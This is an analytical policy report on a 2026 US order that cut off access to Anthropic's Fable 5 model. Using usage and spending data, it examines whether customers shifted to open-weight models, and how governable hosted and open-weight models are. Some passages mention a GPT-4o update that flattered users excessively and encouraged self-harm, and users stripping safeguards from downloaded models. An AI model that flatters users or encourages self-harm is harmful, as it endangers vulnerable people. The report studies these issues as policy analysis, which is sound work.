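The companies have also tightened access themselves. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

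On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had released Fable 5.2 earlier that month. Amodei gave no date for ending the pause, so customers can't plan around the next model.

Both decisions are strict access rules that give the public no access, but they apply to models that customers did not yet have. A firm that had hoped to use GPT-6.1 Astra in October could keep using what it already had. It might still have switched to a competitor for a better model, but not because it feared being cut off.

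### What governments and firms said they would do

Foreign politicians reacted to the June order within a day or two. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later.

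The US government had recently had the same concern. A national security memorandum of 5 June told agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depended on. One week later, the government made Anthropic impose a nearly identical cutoff on allied governments.

Many governments said they wanted "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under their own control. Sung Kim, who founded the South Korean company Upstage, said after the order that the country should become as self-reliant as possible. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes analysts who expected governments and companies to explore Chinese open-source models and models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. These were intentions and forecasts, made within days of the cut-off. South Korea had already launched a state-backed competition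 to build Korean-language models, so the order can't have been the original motive for the competition.

Japan, by contrast, reportedly suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which would replace one American hosted model with another. If it did, the US government would lose no control, and Japan would be just as exposed to the next letter.

When Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, it said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" or be subject to sudden withdrawal. Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on 15 June. Investors may have expected frightened customers to move to Zhipu, or they may simply have liked the new model. The statement was advertising, much like the European encryption companies' promises of products without back doors, and it doesn't show that anyone switched.

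Lawyers mostly recommended hedging against the loss of a model. Spencer Fane, an American law firm, advised customers to write contracts that cover a government-ordered shutdown of a model and require the supplier to give notice of one and show that it can switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every piece of their software that might call a restricted model.

Critics of the order predicted that it would hurt defenders more than attackers. CEPA argued that many Chinese models have weaker safeguards than Fable 5, would probably match its abilities within months, and are entirely outside American export controls. Any customers who moved to them would become harder for Washington to oversee, but this is an objection to strict regulation rather than volatile regulation.

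EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s in court, drew a comparison with that period. It argued that computer code is a form of speech and that the government should not restrict it without clear and fair standards. This argument is mainly constitutional and does not depend on whether customers waited for Fable 5 to return. The comparison is less useful for predicting what users do, because the encryption rules seldom took away a product that people already relied on.

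## Did users move to open-weight models when access was cut?

Three years before the June order, a temporary ban in Italy let researchers see what people do when they suddenly lose access to an AI model. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to its objections.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

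Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared how the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France changed after the Italian ban, using data from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half, relative to the other two countries, on the first two working days. The effect had disappeared by the next three working days. Broader measures of output didn't fall significantly even at first.

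Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced their earlier result, though it is still quoted. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers over 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and finds no significant change in overall output. Less experienced Italians were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

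Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different answer in a longer study, *Beyond Code*, which tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 per cent, and that beginners lost the most. The 2024 study could easily have missed a loss of that size, because it covered only four working days on each side of the ban and programming projects often take weeks. The short window doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about beginners.

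How Italians got round the ban is more relevant to displacement than how much code they wrote. The 2023 study compared Italy with a combination of other EU countries that had followed similar trends. On the first working day after the ban, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index. They averaged 21 points higher over the week. People may search for a VPN without using one, but the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals internet addresses, also rose by about 9 per cent. The number using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

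So Italians mostly looked for another route to the product they already had. A programmer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI could see the questions and close the account. The Italian authority lost more oversight, because it could no longer tell from an internet address that the user was in Italy. VPN use was probably far from universal. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, and if everyone had quickly regained access, productivity should not have stayed down for a month.

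Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, so its users had to choose a different model or wait. A VPN would not have helped them, although it could get around Italy's ban because that service kept running everywhere else.

### Where Fable 5's users went

Most of the programmers in the best available study chose another Claude model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the cut-off. It tracked their model use through the labels that Anthropic's coding tool attaches to proposed code changes. In those three days, 82 per cent of their labelled changes had the Fable 5 label. During the suspension, 75 per cent had the Opus 4.8 label. In the two weeks after access returned, only 27 per cent had the Fable 5 label.

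These percentages cover only work done with Claude, so a programmer who moved entirely to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would drop out of them. The study also counted every change these people proposed, with or without a Claude label, and found 4.8 a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. They kept working, but the total doesn't show which tools they used.

The slow return to Fable 5 looks like the hysteresis that the theory of sunk costs predicts, but the product had also become less attractive. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, reports that Anthropic automatically passed some coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8, halved the weekly usage allowance and planned to charge through credits after 7 July. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and some programmers may have discovered during the suspension that the cheaper model was good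 enough.

The suspension was also a mild test of what happens when people lose a tool they depend on. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and its users could go back to the model they had been using the week before. In the earlier worked example, disruption makes an unprotected user leave, and the suspension caused little disruption. The research firm Forrester similarly said, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, that companies had not had time to build the model deeply into their work. A sudden order against a model that a hospital or bank had relied on for two years could have a much larger effect.

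### OpenRouter in June

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, provides evidence about users who left Anthropic altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each company's share of tokens. The post concluded that Anthropic's share was shrinking and that most of the lost share had gone to GLM.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | GLM |
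|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 0% |
| 9–15 (launch and cut-off) | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 6.7% |

The zeros for GLM in the weekly table are wrong, apparently because the table counts only GLM-5.2. Daily figures in the same post show that an older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day at the start of June. That is about 440 billion a week, or 1.8 per cent of the platform's 24 trillion. With both models included, GLM's share rose from just under 2 per cent to about 7 per cent in three weeks, which is still a big gain.

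The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on the starting week. Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points from launch week, when many people were trying out Fable 5, but by only 1.5 points from the week before launch. The platform was also growing fast, so Anthropic's traffic rose even as its share fell. It handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June, before Fable 5 launched, and 5.6 trillion in the last week, after Fable 5 was switched off, an increase of over a fifth.

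GLM's gain came at least as much from other Chinese companies as from American ones. DeepSeek lost 6.8 percentage points between the first and last weeks, over four times as much as Anthropic. The published shares of GLM's developer, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent, which all publish open-weight models, together went from 67 per cent to 66 per cent. There was a lot of switching, but much of it was between Chinese open-weight models.

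The data aren't reliable enough to treat small changes as real. The published shares add up to nearly 100 per cent in the first week but only 95 per cent in the last, so the post may have treated smaller companies differently from week to week. The volumes are even less reliable. A June update from an investment research firm, quoted in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts DeepSeek's traffic at 3 trillion tokens a day, about three times what the weekly shares imply.

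The order looks less important over a longer period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a combined share of 33.0 per cent in the week before Fable 5's launch. Hürriyet Daily News reported a fall from 55 per cent in January to that low, so almost all of the fall probably happened before the cut-off, at about one point a week. Their share fell another 3.6 points in the following three weeks, or 1.2 points a week, which is hardly different.

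Other data also show that the shift to Chinese models started much earlier. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese open-weight developers' share of the tokens it tracked rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to mid-April. The American share also kept falling after Fable 5 came back. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts the closed models of four American companies at 23 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in July, although people were using them more in absolute terms.

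### What else GLM-5.2 had going for it

GLM-5.2 arrived on OpenRouter on 16 June, four days after the order. It would probably have done well whenever it was released. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding tasks that take hours. It was also much cheaper than competing models. The prices below come from Taboga, and the last column gives the cost of running a standard set of tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

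| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |

Running the test set on GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much as running it on Fable 5. This is a fairer comparison than the price per token, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer. GLM-5.2 also produced text more than twice as fast.

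Price matters a great deal to many, but not all, OpenRouter customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, found that overall demand was not very sensitive to price. Companies with critical work would pay for the best model, while hobbyists and developers running large automated jobs flocked to cheap ones. Customers are more sensitive to price when they can buy the same model elsewhere. For open models that several companies host, an estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) implies that a company raising its price by 10 per cent loses about 11 per cent of its traffic.

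The daily figures allow a rough test of whether users were reacting to the US order or trying a new product. When Fable 5 went offline on a Friday evening, GLM-5.1 was already available, and the US government couldn't switch it off. But its traffic didn't rise that weekend. It handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion a day. On Tuesday, when Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, GLM-5.1's traffic jumped to 231 billion. *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine whether developers were trying both versions or their software was automatically falling back on the older one. In either case, the surge came with the launch rather than immediately after the order.

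Some of the interest faded quickly. Combined daily use of the two GLM models reached 600 billion tokens on 17 June and then settled at about 330 billion.

This doesn't rule out an effect of the order. GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5, leaving frightened customers to wait for a better substitute. The cut-off may also have persuaded some people to try GLM-5.2 when they would otherwise have ignored it, since newspapers covered both in the same articles. If so, the order and the launch each increased the other's effect, and it would make little sense to divide GLM's growth between them.

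But Chinese models have also gained users quickly when nobody had cut off an American one. The research organisation RAND estimated that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent within two months of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *Quantitative Analysis*. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Fable 5 was available again. Taboga reports that the company had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

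### American companies kept paying Anthropic

Company spending data show almost no sign of an exodus. Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, publishes a monthly index of what American businesses pay for AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 42.4 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 percentage points from May, even though Anthropic's best model was unavailable for more than half the month. The share rose to 43.5 per cent in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8 per cent in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

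Ramp can't directly see which companies use open-weight models, so it counts those that pay for model-serving platforms, which give customers access to many models through one connection. Among businesses that spend money on AI, 4.5 per cent used such a platform in January, 5.8 per cent in June, 6.1 per cent in July and 6.4 per cent in August. Before the summer, that share had been growing by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, and it continued to grow at about the same rate. If the order had sent companies looking for alternatives, growth should have sped up. The share using open-weight models through these platforms is probably lower, since the platforms also carry closed models.

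These companies were not leaving American suppliers either. In June, 93.2 per cent of the businesses that used a model-serving platform also paid Anthropic, and 96.4 per cent paid Anthropic, OpenAI or both. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 at the median AI-spending business. Ramp thinks the cheaper models let them do more with AI, since their total spending wasn't falling. The pattern is also consistent with hedging, but companies that wanted cheap software for routine jobs would show the same pattern.

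Some evidence in Ramp's July report goes against the theory that volatile rules deter new customers before they drive away existing ones. Growth in the number of businesses paying OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, had slowed in recent months, but Ramp says businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American suppliers.

One result does fit the theory. A month after Fable 5's return, it accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25 per cent of OpenAI's. A company that feared another cut-off would avoid building on Fable 5 but keep using Anthropic's other models. Ramp attributes Fable 5's low share to its price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Price is the simpler explanation, particularly as the government had also restricted GPT-5.6 before its release, but the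 spending data don't rule out fear of another cut-off.

Data from Okta, a software company that manages employees' logins, provide weak evidence of hedging. The share of its customers using only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. The suspension covered part of June, but a one-month change can't show that it was the cause, and companies were adding AI products anyway. Developers on OpenRouter hedge less than one might expect, with only 35.8 per cent of applications there using two or more models in the latest month covered by *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. But OpenRouter makes switching easy, so some developers may feel that an account there is enough of a backup.

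### Why the two sources disagree

The OpenRouter and Ramp figures appear to conflict because they measure different things. OpenRouter counts tokens, so one developer running an automated coding program all night can outweigh thousands of people who ask a few questions a day. Ramp counts companies, so a business that pays Anthropic $20 a month counts the same as one that pays $2 million.

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on output from Fable 5, which buys 20 million tokens at $50 per million. It then starts spending another $100 a month on GLM-5.2 for routine work, which buys almost 23 million tokens. More than half of the company's tokens now come from an open-weight model, but it spends as much on Anthropic's model as before. Token data would make it look as if the company had mostly switched to GLM, while Ramp's index would still show it paying Anthropic.

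Something like this move to open-weight models has happened on a large scale at Vercel, whose gateway connects developers' software to AI models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens in August but received only 14 per cent of estimated spending. On average, a token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much.

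Ramp's data could instead understate how much work moved to open-weight models. A company that moved 90 per cent of its work from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 but kept one Claude subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer. A company that used GLM through its ordinary cloud account, or ran it on its own machines, would probably not appear among the users of model-serving platforms.

OpenRouter's customers also differ from the wider market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as application developers who want to be able to switch, and as the part of the market most sensitive to price and quality. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which tend to move more slowly because they test a model carefully before building it into their systems. If the order moved anyone within three weeks, it should have moved OpenRouter's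 customers. Their usage is therefore a good place to look for an early effect, but it can't reliably show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Neither source shows much about the foreigners the order was aimed at. Ramp covers only American businesses, and the token shares from OpenRouter and Vercel combine customers from every country. So the best evidence that customers stayed comes from American businesses. They have much less reason to worry about the next order than a company in Seoul or Munich does, because Washington might keep American customers connected next time.

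### July to November

Use of open-weight models rose much faster after the suspension than during it. At Vercel, their share of tokens was below 10 per cent in December 2025, 36 per cent in July and 56 per cent in August. Databricks, a data company whose gateway serves larger firms, recorded a similar rise later, from 7.3 per cent of its customers' tokens in July to 30.9 per cent in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). Databricks' index draws on more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026).

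The growth could be a delayed response to the June order. A large company may take months to approve a new supplier, so a decision made in anger in June might not appear in the data until October. The Databricks figures are the strongest support for this explanation because they cover slow-moving companies that OpenRouter misses and show growth continuing long after the headlines stopped.

Any effect of the access cuts is hard to isolate because open-weight models became more attractive over the same months for reasons unrelated to US policy. Kimi K3 came out in July with scores close to those of the best American models. By September the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a common index and cost 60 per cent as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The reasons Fortune (2026) gave for American companies trying Chinese models included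 a lower price, the freedom to adapt the model and greater control, including assurance that a supplier wouldn't train a rival product on their data. A company that wants control may be worried about export orders, but it may equally want to protect trade secrets.

American companies have also released open-weight models, so part of the growth at Vercel and Databricks may have gone to models from American developers.

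Closed models were also becoming cheaper, which should have slowed the shift. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's November update, reports that the average price businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell by 41 per cent between March and early autumn, and by a further 21 per cent in about a month. By October, 44.8 per cent of American businesses were paying Anthropic and 40.6 per cent were paying OpenAI, both more than in August. SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, was the fastest-growing supplier, and its share rose by 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3 per cent. Companies that added SpaceXAI as a backup became less dependent on Anthropic, but the Commerce Department could restrict Grok, another hosted American model, with the same kind of letter.

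Five months after the order, American businesses were sending far more of their tokens to open-weight models and were also more likely to pay Anthropic. Both changes would make sense if businesses were using cheap open-weight models for additional work. Fear of the US government could explain part of the shift to open-weight models, but on its own it would not lead more businesses to pay Anthropic.

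### How to isolate the effect of the order

A convincing study would follow the same customers across every supplier, before and after 12 June, and record both tokens and spending. It would need to run for at least a year, since large companies switch slowly and some early switchers come back. It would also have to include users outside the United States.

Comparing those foreign users with American ones could get around the problem of GLM-5.2. Both groups lost Fable 5 at the same moment and got it back on the same day, and both were offered GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese model, at the same price when it arrived four days into the suspension. But the order named only foreigners as its target, so they had more reason to expect another one. Researchers could compare American and foreign customers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and then make the same comparison among customers who had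 never used it. If foreign customers switched suppliers more than Americans did, and the gap was larger among Fable 5 users, neither the price of GLM-5.2 nor the inconvenience of losing Fable 5 would explain the difference.

A weakness of that design is that foreign and American companies' choices of models could already have been diverging before June. Foreign companies had other reasons to want independence from American technology, and American companies may avoid Chinese models because their own government is suspicious of them. Researchers would have to check several months of earlier data and, if the choices were already diverging, test whether they diverged faster after the order.

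Even a clean result would measure the combined effect of an order's strictness and suddenness. To learn about suddenness alone, researchers could ask corporate software buyers to choose between hypothetical AI services that differ in price, quality, the chance of losing access and the amount of notice. If buyers would pay much more for a guaranteed six months' warning when the chance of losing access was the same, that would be good evidence that volatility itself matters. But people don't always do what they say they would in a survey, just as some of the Italians who searched for a VPN probably never installed one.

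OpenRouter could do much of the study of actual behaviour with its own records, which show which accounts sent requests to Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and which other models on the platform those accounts used afterwards. The records don't cover customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so studying large companies, where a permanent move would matter most, would require the suppliers' sales records.

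## Are open-weight models harder to govern than hosted ones?

Most of the measured growth in open-weight model use in 2026 passed through gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel, where a company can still record requests and refuse to serve a customer. Companies mostly can't do this when people download a model and run it on their own machines, so only these users have clearly moved to a less governable alternative.

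### Three ways to run a model

The table compares three common arrangements on the four parts of governability.

| | Closed model on a provider's servers | Open-weight model served by a cloud company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | The provider knows the account holder, though not always the person typing | The cloud company knows the account holder | Nobody has to know, though a download site may have a record |
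| See use | The provider can log and screen requests | The cloud company can log and screen requests, but the model's developer usually can't | Only the user can |
| Withdraw access | The provider can close one account or switch the model off for everyone | The cloud company can close the account, but the customer can take the same model to another host | Nobody can do it remotely, so an authority would have to find the machines |
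| Hold someone responsible | A named company and its customer | The cloud company and its customer, with a developer who may be abroad | The user, if investigators can find them |

Anthropic decides who may offer Fable 5, but any company with enough hardware can offer GLM-5.2. If a German manufacturer switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 hosted by an American cloud company, Washington could put pressure on that company, as it did on Anthropic, but the manufacturer could then take the same work to a host in another country. A host can also filter out dangerous requests, but a customer who dislikes the filter can look for a host without one.

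If the manufacturer used Zhipu's own servers in China, Beijing would gain the control that Washington lost. Many foreign customers don't want that. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Distrust of China may therefore keep many users of Chinese models on American or European servers.

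Some customers rent computers from a cloud company and load the model's weights themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying and can switch off the machines, but it doesn't usually see what the customer asks the model.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could publish a corrected version and ask download sites to remove the old one, but people could still use and share existing copies.

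A downloaded model works without any connection to its developer, so nobody can monitor all the copies from one place. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as people alter and share copies of an open-weight model. Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, hosts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. If one of them causes harm, the blame might lie with Alibaba, any of several people who changed the model, or the person who used it, and they may all be in different countries.

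### What developers can do before release

Developers lose most of their control over an open-weight model when they release it, so they have to do most of the safety work beforehand. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the most durable defences, because it leaves no hidden knowledge for users to recover.

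Filtering training data is far from a complete solution. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, three of which concern training data. One team filtered the data using less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but one version of it did not work on gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit a model's ability to hack without making it useless for defence, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. This gap is serious because hacking was the ability that worried officials in June.

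Copies of an open-weight model are also hard to trace after release. Developers can hide identifying marks in a model or its output, but these marks are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the weights.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Zhipu first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and until then it could still have decided to withhold them.

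Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because they can't rely on monitoring to catch misuse. Their framework would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain red lines. Zhipu, a leading developer of open-weight models, helped write it, and it is encouraging that such a company has accepted these arguments in print. But the framework is voluntary, and Zhipu's business depends on continuing to release models.

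The danger a release adds also depends on what people can already get. A new model that only matches cheap, widely available ones adds little. But Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one looks acceptable by itself.

### What authorities can still reach

According to Cheung and Wang, the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of some closed models, exempted published ones. An authority can still act on the companies and equipment people need to use the weights. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

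Regulators could start with the sites where people download open-weight models. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government can give it orders. If Hugging Face removed a model, casual users would find it much harder to get, but foreign sites and private copies would remain.

Cloud companies are more useful to an authority because they can see what customers do. Microsoft and Google both sell access to open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Those conditions would have given hosts a strong reason to watch their customers closely, but also a reason to drop Chinese models.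 Some customers might then have moved to foreign hosts or their own machines.

Running the strongest open-weight models privately takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of one Nvidia H200 chip. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. An organisation operating at this scale will usually leave a trail of purchases and electricity bills, much like a Bitcoin mine. The hardest copies to find are therefore likely to be small models on ordinary computers, and these models are also the weakest. Chip controls can limit how many people run the large models, but they do little to stop a government or criminal group that already has the hardware.

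Governments can also restrict which AI models their own agencies use. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. A proposed section of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, or models substantially derived from theirs, so a supplier couldn't avoid the ban by slightly modifying a model and renaming it. Both were still proposals when Zhou (2026) described them in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If they pass, they could affect much more than government use, because a software company that wants federal contracts may decide not to use Chinese models in any of its products.

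### What Washington has done about Chinese models

The US government has repeatedly considered harsher measures and then held back. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, the trade blacklist it had used against Huawei, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

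The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea. Senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations then signed an open letter warning against broad restrictions, Lawfare reports. Most of the big technology companies that signed it had a commercial interest in open models.

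The administration backed off, at least for a time. The testing framework it completed that summer covers models before release and explicitly excludes open models once they are published. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had neither blacklisted the Chinese open-weight developers nor banned commercial use of their models. But an American company that had built a product on Kimi K3 had spent months not knowing whether it could keep using the model. It was in a similar position to Fable 5's customers, except that the possible ban was on the substitute.

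American pressure has focused more on what Chinese developers need to build their next models. White House officials have objected to large-scale, covert distillation, which they describe as theft (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). In October Anthropic announced defences that it said had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. The November chip rule then limited Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes these restrictions on chips and model outputs as a severe threat to Chinese developers. The restrictions may weaken or delay future Chinese models, but they don't affect the weights people already have.

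### Will Beijing keep allowing open releases?

The Chinese government has more power than Washington over the next Chinese model because it can stop a company from publishing the weights. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. Open models have brought Chinese companies users and attention abroad, and Cheung and Wang add that the models give Chinese chipmakers something to design their products around. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

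There are signs that China may restrict its strongest models. In June and early July, the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, covering both open and closed models (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). The legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed a three-tier system in May, at a roundtable organised by a Chinese court. Developers would only have to file ordinary open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would normally have to keep the most sensitive technology closed.

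On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts internet access to models hosted by their developers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the AI items are part of a list of 40 technologies, of which 14 would be barred from export and 26 would need a licence. Six days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). That suggests Beijing wants to approve open releases case by case rather than end them.

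The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, because Beijing would let foreigners use hosted models freely but would control the transfer of the weights. If the draft becomes law, it could push foreign customers towards servers run by Chinese companies, where Beijing could monitor them and cut them off much more easily.

Chinese companies might also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, but resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Both Alibaba and Moonshot now want a share of the revenue that other hosts earn from their models. To collect it, they will need to know who the large hosts are. The developers, and potentially the Chinese government, would then have some of the information that an open release normally gives up.

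A customer who chose a Chinese open-weight model to escape sudden American rules would still depend on Beijing for the next version. The customer's existing copy would keep working, so the disruption would be much milder than losing Fable 5 overnight. But models go out of date within months, so a company that needs to stay near the frontier can't rely on an old copy for long.

### What open weights make easier to check

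Publishing a model's weights makes its users harder to monitor, but it also lets outside researchers inspect the model for hidden flaws and check the developer's claims without asking permission. Some research into how models work is impossible without the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies on them for part of its work.

Hosting can limit how thoroughly agencies test a model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights, and could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. An agency with the weights can run any test it has the computing power for.

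Open-weight models also give users control of their data, so a hospital can analyse patients' records on its own machines without sending them to a supplier. They may also help defenders against cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate an attack that had compromised its systems, because hosted models had blocked the work. The same lack of restrictions would also help an attacker.

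Some people run open models themselves because they don't trust hosted ones to stay available and unchanged. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run their own models. Members valued reliability, privacy and freedom from unstable platforms, but poorer performance and difficult software put many off. The discussions it covers end in January 2025, so members were probably thinking of companies changing their products rather than governments banning them. The evidence of their motives is direct, but it comes from enthusiasts, who are much more willing than most businesses to put up with the inconvenience.

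### Less governable but also less capable

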